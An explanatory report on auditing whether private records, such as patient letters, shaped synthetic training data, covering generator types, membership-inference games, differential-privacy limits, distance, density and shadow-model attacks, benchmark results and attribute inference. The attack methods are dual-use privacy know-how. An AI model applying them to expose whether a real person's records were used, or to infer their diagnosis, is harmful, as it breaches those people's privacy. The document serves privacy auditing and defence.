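# Can auditors detect whether specific private records shaped a model's synthetic training data?

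## How can a private record shape synthetic training data?

Synthetic data is computer-generated data that stands in for records of real people or events. AI developers train models on it when real data are scarce, expensive or too sensitive to use directly. Some synthetic data is made without private records, for example by running a physics simulation or asking a general-purpose language model to invent customer complaints. Such data often doesn't closely resemble real data, so developers also make synthetic data from real records, including patient files, emails and customer documents. Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *How to DP-fy Your Data*, a survey written mostly at Google, call the belief that synthetic data made from real records is inherently private "a common and dangerous misconception". A procedure that captures useful information from records can easily carry over personal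 information too.

In a hypothetical case, a clinic stores 10,000 patient letters with a software vendor that has promised not to train AI on them. The letters are private records, meaning that each is one person's data and none is public. The vendor runs them through a generator, which is any model or procedure that turns private records into synthetic data. The generator produces 100,000 synthetic letters about patients who do not exist. The vendor then trains its medical writing assistant, the final model, on the synthetic letters but never on the real ones. Whether the vendor broke its promise depends partly on whether the promise covered derivatives, meaning anything made from the private records, including synthetic data.

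One of the 10,000 letters is about Mrs Adler, a 71-year-old retired beekeeper who fainted at choir practice and turned out to have a rare tumour of the adrenal gland. Most of her letter covers routine details, such as her blood pressure, a list of tablets and a follow-up in six weeks, and hundreds of other letters contain similar ones. The tumour, the choir practice and her phone number appear in no other letter.

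### Where the letter enters

Suppose first that the vendor wants a table rather than prose. It reduces each letter to a row with age, postcode, diagnosis, drug and outcome. A statistical generator then counts how often values and combinations of values occur, and draws new rows that roughly reproduce those counts. Mrs Adler's row adds one to every count it belongs to. She is one of several hundred women over 70 with high blood pressure, so her row has almost no effect on that count. But her row raises the count for adrenal tumours in her postcode from zero to one, and without it that combination might never appear in the synthetic table.

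Other table generators are neural networks. Ganev and De Cristofaro (2026), in *Rethinking Anonymity Claims in Synthetic Data Generation*, list the main families, including generative adversarial networks, diffusion models and transformers, which are also the design behind today's language models. Training software measures how badly the network reproduces the real rows and adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to reduce the error. Mrs Adler's row influences those small adjustments each time training passes over the table, but it has no single location in the finished network.

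To generate synthetic letters, the obvious choice is for the vendor to fine-tune a language model, which means continuing an existing model's training on new text. In the usual method, as Ponomareva and colleagues describe it, the developer puts a short prefix before each private text (such as "Clinic letter, endocrinology") and trains the model to continue the prefix with the text. The developer then gives the model the same prefix repeatedly and collects new continuations. Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) built such a pipeline for study in *The Canary's Echo*. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B, an openly available language model, on film review excerpts and news articles, then sampled synthetic reviews and articles from it. In a pipeline like this, training on Mrs Adler's letter adjusts the model's weights. Those adjustments slightly affect every synthetic letter, and the vendor can sample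 as many as it likes.

The vendor could also skip training and put each private letter in a language model's prompt, asking for a rewrite. *Phantoms and Disclosures* (Amin, Das and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the common techniques. Ten rewrites of each letter would give the vendor its 100,000 synthetic letters. The model's weights would not change, and Mrs Adler's letter would influence only its own ten rewrites. Those ten might omit her name but still mention the bees and the choir.

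The remaining method uses private records only to choose among synthetic ones. In private evolution, a public model first writes a pool of candidate letters from generic prompts. Software then turns every candidate and every real letter into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and casts one vote per real letter for the nearest candidate. The candidates with the most votes survive, the public model writes variations on them, and the process repeats. The public model never sees Mrs Adler's letter, which only contributes one vote per round. But if a candidate about an adrenal tumour appears, her vote may be what keeps it in the pool, and Ponomareva and colleagues warn that private attributes can leak in this way. They also say that in practice the method yields no more synthetic records than there were private ones, so a vendor with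 ten times as many probably used a different method.

Whichever generator is used, the last step is to train the final model on the synthetic letters. Mrs Adler's letter can affect that model only through what the synthetic letters carry, which may be something obvious, like her phone number, or something no reader would spot. Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) point out in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* that a record can have a diffuse influence, slightly shifting the mix of words or concepts across a whole synthetic dataset without any one synthetic record looking like the original.

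### What the auditor can examine

The clinic grows suspicious, hires an auditor, and gives the auditor its original letters. How much the auditor can do depends on what the vendor hands over.

With access to the generator, the auditor can measure the probability it assigns to the exact wording of Mrs Adler's letter, or enter her first sentence and see whether the generator produces the second. With access only to the synthetic data, the auditor can search the 100,000 files for copies, near-copies or telltale word sequences, but can't prompt the generator for more text. Ponomareva and colleagues illustrate the difference with a credit card number. An attacker who knows the words that precede the number can enter them into a generator, whereas an attacker with a fixed dataset has to hope those words occur in it. An auditor with access only to the final model can enter prompts, but that model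 was never trained on the original letters, and its other training data may obscure whatever the synthetic letters contributed.

Researchers don't agree on names for some of these situations. *Empirical Evaluation of Structured Synthetic Data Privacy Metrics* (2025) uses "no-box" for an attacker who has the synthetic data but no information about the model, "black-box" for one who can run the training algorithm without seeing inside it, and "white-box" for one who has the full implementation. *Synth-MIA* (2025), which tests attacks on synthetic tables, also uses "no-box" but notes that other researchers call the same situation "black-box". Stating what the auditor has avoids this confusion.

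Detecting a private record's influence gets harder from generator to synthetic data to final model. *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath, 2013) proves a form of the data-processing inequality. If the private letters affect the synthetic data only through the generator, then some test on the generator can match the error rates of any test on the synthetic data. This is because anyone who holds the generator can sample a synthetic dataset from it and run the data test on that. Likewise, anyone who holds the synthetic letters can train a model on them and test the model. Evidence about Mrs Adler can be lost at each step, and later steps can't restore it.

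The theorem compares the best possible tests, but auditors only have the tests that someone has invented, so a clever test on the data may beat a crude one on the generator. The theorem's assumption can also fail. If the vendor compares finished synthetic letters with the real ones and keeps the best matches, the real letters influence the data again after the generator has run. Rewriting and private evolution break the assumption completely when "the generator" means a public model, because that model's weights are the same whether or not the vendor used the clinic's letters. An auditor would learn nothing from inspecting those weights. Apart from the vendor's own prompts and logs, the synthetic data is then the earliest place where a trace could be.

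Vendors may also no longer have the generator. Ganev and De Cristofaro describe how early synthetic-data companies, roughly from 2018 to 2022, produced one dataset and discarded the model, while newer products let customers query the model itself. Ponomareva and colleagues see a privacy advantage in being able to delete the generator once the data exists. Deletion does protect against theft of the model, but it also deprives the clinic's auditor of the best evidence.

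### Membership as a game

Membership inference is a test that guesses whether a given record was among the data that went into a generator or model. Researchers define it as a game, which for Mrs Adler's letter goes like this:

1. A referee sets aside her letter, keeps the other 9,999 and flips a fair coin.
2. On heads, the referee adds her letter and runs the vendor's pipeline. On tails, the referee runs it without her letter.
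3. The auditor receives her letter and the result of the run: the generator, the synthetic letters or the final model.
4. The auditor answers "in" or "out".

An auditor who guesses at random wins half the time. Meeus and colleagues use a game of this form, with the rest of the dataset held fixed. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) uses a slightly different game. The referee trains the model first, then shows the auditor either a record from the training set or a fresh one from the same source.

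The auditor already knows what the letter contains, so the test can reveal only whether the letter was used to produce the synthetic data. That alone can matter a good deal. *Synth-MIA* gives the example of an insurer that tests whether a new applicant was among the patients behind a hospital's public synthetic cancer dataset, where a positive result would disclose the applicant's diagnosis.

Most tests produce a score, such as the probability a model assigns to the letter, and classify the letter as used when the score passes a threshold. The true positive rate is the share of used records that the test flags, and the false positive rate is the share of unused records that it flags. If a test flags 300 of 1,000 used letters and 10 of 1,000 unused letters, the rates are 30% and 1%. Lowering the threshold raises both. At a 1% false positive rate, a test run on all 10,000 letters of a vendor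 that had used none of them would flag about 100.

The AUC (area under the curve) summarizes performance over all thresholds as the chance that the test scores a random used record higher than a random unused one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Carlini and colleagues object to relying on such averages. A test that is always right about ten of the clinic's patients and guesses at random on the other 9,990 has an accuracy of 50.05% and an AUC barely above 0.5. A test that is slightly better than chance on every patient can have the same accuracy, but the first test leaves those ten patients with no privacy. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate, such as 0.1%. This measure also suits an auditor who intends to accuse someone, because a false accusation is the more serious mistake.

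To measure any of these rates, an auditor needs records whose status is known for certain. One way to get them is to use canaries, which are artificial records inserted on purpose so that the auditor can look for their traces later. The clinic could write letters about invented patients, flip a coin for each, and add a letter to the vendor's files only if its coin lands heads. The remaining letters serve as the comparison group. These letters are included at random, unlike Mrs Adler's, but the clinic has to do this before it sends the files to the vendor.

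The other standard tool is the shadow model, or reference model, which is a copy of the pipeline that the auditor trains with or without a given record to learn how that record affects the results. In the method of Carlini and colleagues, the auditor trains several copies with the record and several without it, and measures each copy's error on that record. This gives two bell curves, one for "in" and one for "out", and the auditor checks which curve makes the real model's error more likely. When only synthetic data is available, each copy must also go through the sampling step so that its output is comparable to the real pipeline's. Meeus and colleagues note that fine-tuning many copies of a large language model quickly becomes prohibitively expensive, and that the auditor also needs data resembling the private records, in this case similar clinic letters.

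### A ceiling on every test

The game also gives a plain reading of differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one record can change what a procedure outputs. Write M for a procedure that involves randomness, D for the dataset with Mrs Adler's letter and D′ for the same dataset without it. M is differentially private, with parameters ε (epsilon) and δ (delta), if for every such pair of datasets, taken in either order, and every set S of possible outputs,

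Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Including her letter can raise the probability of any kind of output to at most e^ε times what it would be without it, plus a small allowance δ. Practitioners usually set δ below one divided by the number of records.

Now let S be the set of outputs that lead the auditor's test to answer "in". The probability on the left is then the true positive rate, and the one on the right is the false positive rate. So, as Erlingsson, Mironov and colleagues (2019), in *That which we call private*, put it in a short proposition, no test can do better than

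true positive rate ≤ e^ε · false positive rate + δ.

At a false positive rate of 1%, ignoring δ, no test can detect more than 2.7% of used letters when ε = 1, or about 20% when ε = 3. When ε = 5 the formula gives 148%, so it sets no limit at that false positive rate, but at a rate of 0.1% it still limits detection to about 15%. These limits apply to every possible test, including those not yet invented. Kairouz and colleagues show that a procedure is differentially private exactly when every test on every such pair of datasets faces limits of this kind. By the same data-processing logic as before, the limit for a differentially private generator also holds for its synthetic data and for any model trained on that data, provided nobody uses the real letters again.

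A generator trained without differential privacy has no such limit on a record's influence. The differential privacy guarantee applies to whatever the developer counted as one record. If Mrs Adler had five letters in the data and the developer treated each letter as a separate record, her own protection would be weaker than the stated ε suggests.

### Used, influential, detectable

Three questions about Mrs Adler's letter are easy to confuse: whether the vendor used it at all, whether it changed the output, and whether an auditor can detect that change.

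Use depends on what the vendor did, and it doesn't require training a generator. An engineer who reads twenty letters to write a better prompt for a public model has used them. Influence depends on what would have happened without the letter. Generators draw at random, so two runs on identical letters differ anyway. The proper comparison is therefore between the range of likely outputs with the letter and the range without it, as in the definition of differential privacy. Detectability also depends on the auditor's access, the test, and how many false alarms are tolerable.

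A vendor can use a letter without it influencing the synthetic data. The vendor's software may load the letter and then drop it as a near-duplicate, or the letter's vote in private evolution may go to a candidate that would have survived anyway. Influence can also escape detection. Meeus and colleagues explain that a fine-tuned model may strongly memorise an unusual record, but ordinary prompts call for ordinary text, so the record seldom appears in the synthetic data. An auditor with access to the generator could therefore find a record that an auditor with only the 100,000 synthetic letters might miss. A synthetic letter can also contain a real patient's phone number even though the vendor never used that patient's letter. Amin and colleagues call this coincidence a phantom disclosure.

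If an auditor has properly ruled out coincidence, a positive finding establishes that a record influenced the synthetic data, and therefore that the vendor used it, whereas a negative finding establishes only that this test, with this access, found nothing. Differential privacy is the extreme case. If the vendor ran the letters through a differentially private generator with a small ε, every test for Mrs Adler's letter must do little better than guessing, even though the vendor used her letter and all the others. If the vendor had promised never to use the letters, no test on her letter alone could reliably show that it had broken that promise. This limit applies to one letter at a time, however. Such a generator is designed to preserve the overall patterns of its source, and 10,000 letters from one clinic have patterns of their own, such as stock phrases, a local mix of diagnoses and a habit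 of booking follow-ups at six weeks. An auditor may still be able to detect those patterns when no single patient's letter is detectable.

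## How well can membership be inferred from synthetic tables?

Suppose the vendor reduced the clinic's letters to a table and ran a table generator on it. The auditor has Mrs Adler's row and the vendor's synthetic table, and wants to know whether her row went into the generator. Attacks on synthetic tables fall into three families, which differ mainly in what else the auditor needs: nothing, a sample of similar real rows, or the means to rerun the generator.

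### Distance, density and reruns

The attack that needs the least computation finds the synthetic row nearest to Mrs Adler's. The distance between two rows is typically the sum of their numerical differences, plus one for every categorical column where they differ. A small distance suggests that the generator may have memorised her row and reproduced it with minor changes. Some versions instead count the synthetic rows within a fixed distance of hers.

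Common rows defeat this attack. A 62-year-old woman with high blood pressure has close neighbours in almost any synthetic table of the region's patients, whether or not the vendor used her row. Density attacks such as DOMIAS allow for this with a reference sample, meaning real rows from the same population that did not go into the generator. The clinic could use patients who registered after the vendor received its files. The score for a row x is

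score(x) = p_S(x) / p_R(x),

where p_S(x) measures how densely the synthetic rows cluster around x, and p_R(x) does the same for the reference rows.

An auditor can roughly estimate the ratio by counting how many of 1,000 synthetic rows and 1,000 reference rows closely resemble the target. For the woman with high blood pressure, the counts might be 60 synthetic and 58 reference rows, a ratio of 1.03. For Mrs Adler, they might be 5 and 1, a ratio of 5. Counting only the synthetic rows would rank the first woman far above Mrs Adler. Mrs Adler's ratio is higher because the synthetic table has more patients like her than expected from the population. The reference counts are least reliable for rare rows, where the attack can reveal the most. If the reference sample had happened to contain two patients like Mrs Adler, her ratio would have halved.

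DOMIAS fits a smooth density curve to each sample instead of counting. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Tabular Synthetic Data Under Conservative Threat Models* (Ward, 2026) introduces Gen-LRA, which reverses the calculation. The auditor fits a density to the reference sample, adds the target row, fits it again, and measures how much more probable the nearby synthetic rows become. In the counting example, adding Mrs Adler raises the number of reference rows near her from 1 to 2. Each of the five synthetic rows near her becomes about twice as probable, and the five together become about 32 times as probable. For the common patient, the count rises from 58 to 59, and her five nearest synthetic rows together become only about 8% more probable.

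The third family is shadow modelling. Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso (2020), in *Synthetic Data*, carried it out on tables as follows:

1. Draw many training sets from a reference dataset, each as large as the vendor's.
2. Run the vendor's generator on each and label the resulting synthetic tables "out".
3. Add Mrs Adler's row to the same training sets, run the generator again and label the results "in".
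4. Reduce every synthetic table to a short list of features, such as column averages, counts of each value, or correlations between columns.
5. Train a classifier to tell "in" from "out" by these features, and apply it to the vendor's actual table.

Later versions use more precise features. In extended-TAPAS, each feature counts the synthetic rows that match the target on a random subset of columns, such as postcode and diagnosis. *The DCR Delusion* (Yao, Krčo and colleagues, 2025) treats extended-TAPAS as the strongest attack on older generators. Yao and colleagues trained 1,000 shadow models for each target row, and each new target needs its own classifier.

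The auditor must also know which generator the vendor ran. *Synth-MIA*, a testbed for attacks on synthetic tables, leaves out shadow modelling partly because anyone publishing synthetic data can defeat it by keeping the generator secret. An auditor under contract may have an advantage over an outside attacker, because the contract can require the vendor to disclose the software and its settings.

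### The test of the anonymity claim

The study by Stadler and colleagues, whose peer-reviewed version appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2022, overturned the belief that synthetic tables are anonymous. Companies had long promoted them that way, arguing that no synthetic row corresponds to a real person, so nobody can link one back. Early attacks seemed to support this claim, because attackers who targeted particular records using only the synthetic output had done little better than guessing.

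Stadler and colleagues used two public tables, a US census extract called Adult and a set of Texas hospital records, and three generators without formal privacy protection. IndHist draws each column independently from its counts, BayNet models which columns depend on which others, and CTGAN is a generative adversarial network. Each generator learned from 1,000 rows and produced 1,000 synthetic rows. The attacker knew the generator and held 10,000 reference rows. On each table, they attacked five randomly chosen records and five outliers, meaning records with rare categories or extreme values, such as a very high hospital bill.

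They reported results as a privacy gain. The attacker's advantage is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. Someone who holds the original table can simply look the person up, which gives an advantage of 1, so

privacy gain = 1 − (true positive rate − false positive rate).

This attacker learns nothing about membership from the synthetic table if the gain is 1, while a gain of 0 means that publishing the synthetic table exposes the person as much as publishing the original would.

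The randomly chosen records had gains close to 1, but most outliers did not. When the attacker used simple summary statistics as features, four of the five Texas outliers had an average gain below 0.8 under all three generators. One had a gain below 0.005 with CTGAN, so the attack on that patient must have had a true positive rate above 99.5% and a false positive rate below 0.5%.

Stadler and colleagues also could not predict who would be exposed. Three Texas outliers had privacy gains below 0.3 with CTGAN, but the same attack was less successful against IndHist, where their gains were as high as 0.77. IndHist was not safe either. On the census table, its lowest gain was 0.64 when the attacker used summary statistics but below 0.32 when the attacker used correlations, and a different person became the most exposed, even though IndHist samples every column independently.

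The study shows that synthetic tables can expose particular people almost completely. It tested five hand-picked outliers per table, used small training sets and assumed an attacker who knew the generator, so its results don't show how many people are this exposed.

Stadler and colleagues also concluded that synthetic data offers no better trade-off between privacy and usefulness than older anonymisation, such as grouping categories and deleting rows with rare values. Deletion at least protects outliers predictably. Scassola, Coser and Saccani (2026) partly disagree in *ReMIA*, where some of the generators they tested protected records better than random noise did for the same realism. All three work for Aindo, a company that sells synthetic data. The two findings can both be right because they compare synthetic data with different older methods.

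### Why unusual rows are exposed

Much of what a generator learns about the data near an outlier comes from the outlier's own row. A model that captures a combination of values as rare as Mrs Adler's must have learned it from her row.

In *Achilles' Heels*, Meeus, Guépin and colleagues (2023) scored each record by its average distance to its nearest neighbours in the real data and attacked the most isolated ones, which raised the success rate of shadow attacks considerably. Scassola and colleagues compared a shadow attack on the most isolated record with one on a record of median isolation, using generators trained on 1,000 census rows. With SynthPop, a widely used statistical generator, the AUC was 0.79 for the isolated record and 0.67 for the median one. With a random-forest generator, the figures were 0.63 and 0.51. Across all the tables and generators where running the attack was feasible,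 it scored above chance in every repetition in 19 of 21 cases for the isolated record and 9 of 21 for the median record.

However, a generator that overfits badly enough also exposes people with typical records. With BayNet, the AUC was 0.83 for the isolated record and 0.82 for the median one. Yao and colleagues attacked every record in a BayNet training set and reached an AUC of at least 0.6 for one in five.

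### A popular check that passes leaky tables

Companies that sell synthetic data rarely run any of these attacks. They commonly check the distance to closest record (DCR), which uses the same measurement as the distance attack but gives one result for the whole table instead of a score for one person. *Holdout-Based Fidelity and Privacy Assessment of Mixed-Type Synthetic Data* (2021) proposed a version that compares each synthetic row with the training data and with an equally large holdout set of real rows the generator never saw. If about half of the synthetic rows lie closer to the training data, the two sets look interchangeable and the check finds no leak. Another version compares the 5th percentile of the distances.

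Yao and colleagues generated more than 10,000 synthetic datasets from three public tables with IndHist, BayNet and CTGAN. They applied the percentile check, then a stricter one that also counted exact copies and compared nearest with second-nearest neighbours. In seven of the nine combinations of table and generator, every dataset passed both. The Extended-TAPAS attack still reached an AUC above 0.8 for some outliers in datasets that had passed. It worked equally well on datasets that passed and those that failed, so the result of the checks did not indicate who was exposed.

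Averaging is part of the reason the check can miss copied records. Suppose a generator trained on 10,000 patients copies 50 of their records into a synthetic table of 10,000 rows. The share of synthetic rows closer to the training data than to held-out data rises from 50% to about 50.25%. That increase is smaller than the expected half-point of random variation, so the table passes the check.

Distance over whole rows also misses partial leaks. A synthetic row might have Mrs Adler's postcode and tumour but differ from her record in every other column. It would be far from her record by any overall distance, but a feature that counts matches on those two columns would include that row.

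Filtering out exact copies does not solve the problem either, and can make it worse. *Holdout-Based Fidelity and Privacy Assessment of Mixed-Type Synthetic Data* points out that if a large synthetic table lacks a row that ought to appear by chance, its absence reveals that the row was in the training data.

Other studies have confirmed that closest-record checks are weak. *Synth-MIA* found a correlation of only 0.225 between the closest-record score and the success of the best attack. Scassola and colleagues found that their version of the check signalled a risk in 3 of 33 cases. A vendor's certificate that its synthetic data passed a distance-to-closest-record (DCR) test is therefore very weak evidence that no private record can be recovered from the data.

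### Success rates at low false positive rates

*Synth-MIA* is the broadest benchmark that reports true positive rates at strict thresholds, covering 48 public tables and nine generators. It uses 13 distance and density attacks, and the figures give the best result among them for each synthetic dataset. The attacker has the synthetic table and, for most attacks, a reference sample.

Byun, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Risk In Context*, applied the same software to generators that need no further training. They put 32, 64 or 128 real rows into the prompt of a general-purpose language model, or into TabPFN v2, a model pretrained on millions of artificial tables, and asked for more rows like them. The model uses the real rows as input whenever it generates new ones. For comparison, they included SMOTE, an old technique that creates rows by interpolating between two real ones.

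The MIDST competition tested what specialists can do with more information. The Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research centre, ran it from December 2024 to February 2025. According to *MIDST Challenge at SaTML 2025* (Shafieinejad, He and colleagues, 2026), the organisers trained diffusion models on samples of 20,000 transactions from a Czech bank. They gave contestants 30 shadow models and revealed which records had trained each one. Contestants in the "black-box" tracks received only synthetic data from the target models, while those in the "white-box" tracks also received the models. The organisers ranked over 700 entries by true positive rate at a 10% false positive rate.

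| Generator | What the attacker has | True positives at 0.1% false positives | At 1% | At 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTGAN (*Synth-MIA*) | Synthetic table, reference sample | 2.8% | 3.9% | 15.4% |
| RealTabFormer, a language-model design (*Synth-MIA*) | Same | 5.4% | 7.2% | 22.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, prompted with rows (Byun and colleagues) | Same | not given | 18.1% | 34.5% |
| SMOTE (Byun and colleagues) | Same | not given | 43.8% | not given |
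| Diffusion model, single table (Shafieinejad and colleagues) | Synthetic table, shadow models | not given | not given | 25% |
| Diffusion model, single table (Shafieinejad and colleagues) | The above and the model | not given | not given | 46% |

A useless test has a true positive rate equal to its false positive rate. Every result in the table is better than that, but most only modestly. The AUCs look even weaker, at 0.54 for CTGAN and 0.59 for RealTabFormer.

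The smallest *Synth-MIA* figures need some caution, though. In its design, a table of 1,000 rows leaves 100 unused rows for measuring false alarms, so a 0.1% false positive rate allows no false alarms. Even a test that scores rows at random will rank about 1% of the used rows above all 100 unused ones, and the best of 13 independent random tests would reach about 3%. The benchmark's attacks are partly correlated and many of its tables may be larger, so the effect is probably smaller, but some of the 2.8% for CTGAN could be luck. A generator with differential privacy at ε = 1, which should limit any test to about 0.3%, also scored 2.8%, so either its software leaks or the measurement is noisy.

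The evidence that attacks work at low false-alarm rates is firmer for diffusion models. Yao and colleagues ran the winning MIDST attacks on ten models of each type, with 200 records used in training and 200 unused records per model. The attacks found more than 10% of the used records with no false alarms, compared with about 0.5% expected by chance. All of those synthetic datasets had passed the DCR check.

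The MIDST result is weak evidence about any one person. The black-box attack flags 25% of used records and 10% of unused ones, so if half of the candidate records were used, a flagged record has a 71% chance of being one of them. An auditor with many records can get stronger evidence. Out of 1,000 rows, the attack should flag about 100 if the vendor used none of them and about 250 if it used them all. A gap that large is hard to attribute to chance, provided the auditor has measured the false positive rate on comparable unused rows. The clinic might therefore learn that the vendor used its table without being able to tell whether the vendor used Mrs Adler's row.

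Language models leak records in a way that ordinary distance measures can miss. They write a row as text, digit by digit, and may copy a string of digits from a real row with one changed. For example, 84,213 and 14,213 are far apart numerically but differ in one digit. Ward's LevAtt attack looks for such copied strings and was near-perfect against some of these generators. Leakage also varies considerably between models. Byun and colleagues measured an average AUC of 0.587 for GPT-4o mini, no worse than for the trained neural generators, and 0.667 for Llama 3.3. Small changes to the prompt, such as asking for fewer rows at a time and including summary statistics, cut the worst-case AUC by up to 14 points. Both models are now old, and given the difference between them, a current model can't be assumed to behave like either.

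### Choosing an attack, and paying for it

No attack is best everywhere. *Ensembling Membership Inference Attacks Against Tabular Generative Models* (Ward, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight attacks on every combination of 57 tables, nine generators and five random seeds, 2,565 in all. The most successful, a neighbour-counting attack called the Data Plagiarism Index, came first in 16% of them. On one generator's output, many pairs of attacks gave opposite verdicts on 20–40% of the records. Rankings also depend on the benchmark. Gen-LRA came first more than twice as often as any rival in separate tests by Ward, but ranked below most of the individual attacks in this one.

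An auditor who runs only one attack may miss a leak that another would find, but running them all and reporting the most alarming result makes a false alarm more likely. Combining the attacks' scores by averaging or majority vote avoids both problems. Combined attacks had the best average ranks, and a randomly chosen combination beat a randomly chosen single attack on AUC in 91% of cases. Combinations were seldom the best option for any particular dataset, so their benefit comes from avoiding bad choices. An auditor who fixes the combination before looking at the vendor's data can also report its false positive rate honestly.

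Shadow modelling remains the strongest option for outliers, but in Scassola and colleagues' experiments, attacking a single record took 1,200 runs of the generator and between 20 and 74 times as much extra data as the training set contained. Their alternative, ReMIA, needs two runs. The tester splits the real records into two groups and trains the generator once on each, producing two synthetic tables. The tester then deliberately overfits a classifier to tell the two tables apart. If the classifier can also tell which group the real records came from, the synthetic tables must contain traces of the individual records.

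ReMIA scored above chance in every repetition in 24 of 33 cases. Its scores correlated fairly well with those of the shadow attack on the median record (0.64), but only weakly with those of the shadow attack on the most isolated record (0.17). It is a good test of whether a generator overfits and needs little compute, but it is a poor guide to how exposed people like Mrs Adler are. Because it requires control over the generator's training data, a vendor can use it to check its own product before release, but the clinic's auditor can't use it to find out whether the vendor trained on the clinic's records last year.

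### Linked tables and hospital time series

Real databases usually link several tables, such as a bank's customers, accounts and transactions. The links give an attacker extra information, but the contestants in MIDST gained little from it. In the white-box track on linked tables, one team reached 35%, and no other submission significantly outperformed guessing. In the black-box track the winner reached 23%, slightly less than on a single table. The winning team did not use the linked tables. It is uncertain whether linked data were harder to attack, because *Winning the MIDST Challenge* (2025), the team's own paper, reports white-box scores from the development phase that were higher on linked tables (45%) than on the single table (36%).

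Ward, Wang and Cheng (2026), in *Finding Connections*, argue that the attacks were flawed because they scored single rows when each person's data was spread over many. Their attack, MT-MIA, treats a customer and all the linked rows as one connected graph, uses a neural network to compress it into a list of numbers, and measures the distance to the nearest synthetic customer. It needs only the synthetic database. They trained three generators on 1,000 users' records from each of three datasets. For one diffusion generator trained on Californian census data, with no false alarms allowed, the best single-table attack found none of the records used in training and MT-MIA found 15%. For another, trained on airline customers' data, the true positive rate at 1% false positives rose from 12% to 31%.

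MT-MIA detected almost nothing on other combinations. Its true positive rate against RealTabFormer never exceeded 3% at a 1% false positive rate, and it did no better than chance against the first diffusion generator on the airline data. RealTabFormer appeared safe because it reproduced the links between tables badly, which left the attack little to detect. The same generator leaked more than any other in *Synth-MIA*, which tested each table on its own.

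The strongest negative result concerns hospital data. In *Generative clinical time series models trained on moderate amounts of patient data* (2026), Zhumagambetov, Giesa and colleagues trained four generators on up to about 21,000 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-IV, a public research database. Each stay included nine measurements over time, such as heart rate and sodium. They then ran distance, density and classifier attacks to infer membership. Every attack performed at chance when the generators had trained on more than 500 stays, but some succeeded below that number, especially against a diffusion model. The results were similar for simple patient attributes, such as age and marital status, so the complexity of time series can't fully explain why the attacks failed.

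They also ran a control that many such studies lack, giving the attacks the real training data instead of synthetic data, which is the easiest possible case. Two of the attacks still failed on the time series once there were more than 250 samples, so their failure on the synthetic data doesn't show whether it leaks. The other attacks succeeded on the real data, so their failure on synthetic data is evidence of protection, though one of them lost its power by 16,000 samples.

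Zhumagambetov and colleagues conclude that such synthetic data can count as anonymous under conditions that a hospital can verify, but their evidence does not support a claim that strong. They tried no shadow-model attack, did not test unusual patients separately, and judged success mainly by the AUC, which would be only 0.505 even if 210 of the 21,000 stays were perfectly detectable. The result does show that an outsider with the synthetic data and a reference sample could not tell whether most patients' records were used in training. The researchers expect the safety margin to shrink as attacks improve.

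### What separates the exposed from the resistant

The number of training records matters because a generator trained on few examples relies more on each one. Byun and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.668 for TVAE, an autoencoder generator, with 32 training rows and 0.587 with 128. Across the tables in *Synth-MIA*, however, the correlation between training size and leakage was only −0.24. In MIDST, the white-box attack still identified 46% of the members for bank models trained on 20,000 rows each. The threshold of 500 in the hospital study is specific to the generators and dataset tested there.

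A more direct cause is overfitting, where a generator fits its training records more closely than other records of the same kind. The diffusion model that leaked in the hospital study produced series much closer to its training data than to the holdout set, and the gap grew as the training set shrank. In *Synth-MIA*, generators that produced more realistic tables also leaked more. This is a problem for vendors, since realism is what makes synthetic data worth training on. A generator can also resist attack just because its tables are unrealistic.

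The attacker's knowledge can matter as much as the choice of generator. In *Synth-MIA*, attacks on TabDDPM, a diffusion model for tables, had a true positive rate of 15.6% at 10% false positives when the attacker had no information about the generator. In MIDST, where most contestants attacked the same design, the best scores were 25% with shadow models and 46% with access to the model itself, though the comparison is rough because the tables were different. Attackers in the hospital study did about as well using reference records from a separate database of other American hospitals as they did using held-out records from MIMIC-IV itself. The clinic's auditor could therefore probably obtain a usable reference sample without the vendor's help, but not the generator or its settings.

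## Can an auditor infer one person's hidden attribute?

A successful membership attack shows that Mrs Adler's row went into the vendor's generator, but she probably cares more about what strangers can learn about her from the synthetic table. Attribute inference tests this. The attacker knows part of her record, such as her age, sex and postcode, and uses the table to guess a missing field, such as her diagnosis.

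The simplest method is to find the synthetic row that best matches a patient's known fields and copy its diagnosis. An attacker can also train a classifier on the synthetic table to predict diagnosis from the other columns, then apply it to her. *Empirical Evaluation of Structured Synthetic Data Privacy Metrics* adds a variant that collects every synthetic row sharing her known fields and guesses their diagnosis if they all have the same one. The clinic's auditor has the real diagnoses, so they can hide one column at a time, run the attack on every patient and check the guesses against the files.

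### Subtracting the population's share

Suppose the synthetic table shows chronic bronchitis in most heavy smokers over 60. The auditor hides the diagnoses of 1,000 such patients, guesses bronchitis for all of them and gets 700 right. This accuracy may not depend on the patients' own records, because the same guess may work just as well for heavy smokers who have never visited the clinic. *Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures* (Francis, 2025) gives the example of an attacker who guesses that construction workers are men. If 98% of them are, the attacker is right 98% of the time without violating anyone's privacy.

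To remove this effect, the auditor repeats the attack on 1,000 similar smokers whose records never reached the vendor. If 700 of those guesses are also right, the attack has found only a fact about smokers. Suppose instead that it succeeds for 760 of the clinic's patients and 700 of the others. Giomi, Wehmeyer and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Framework for Quantifying Privacy Risk in Synthetic Data*, express the excess as a share of the most that any attack could have gained:

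risk = (success on used records − success on unused records) / (1 − success on unused records)

Here that is (0.76 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 0.2. With 1,000 patients in each group, chance typically moves the difference by about two percentage points, so a six-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. With only 100 in each group, the typical movement is about six points, so the same gap could easily be due to chance. The two groups must also be alike in everything that affects diagnosis, which is why a random holdout set makes the best comparison.

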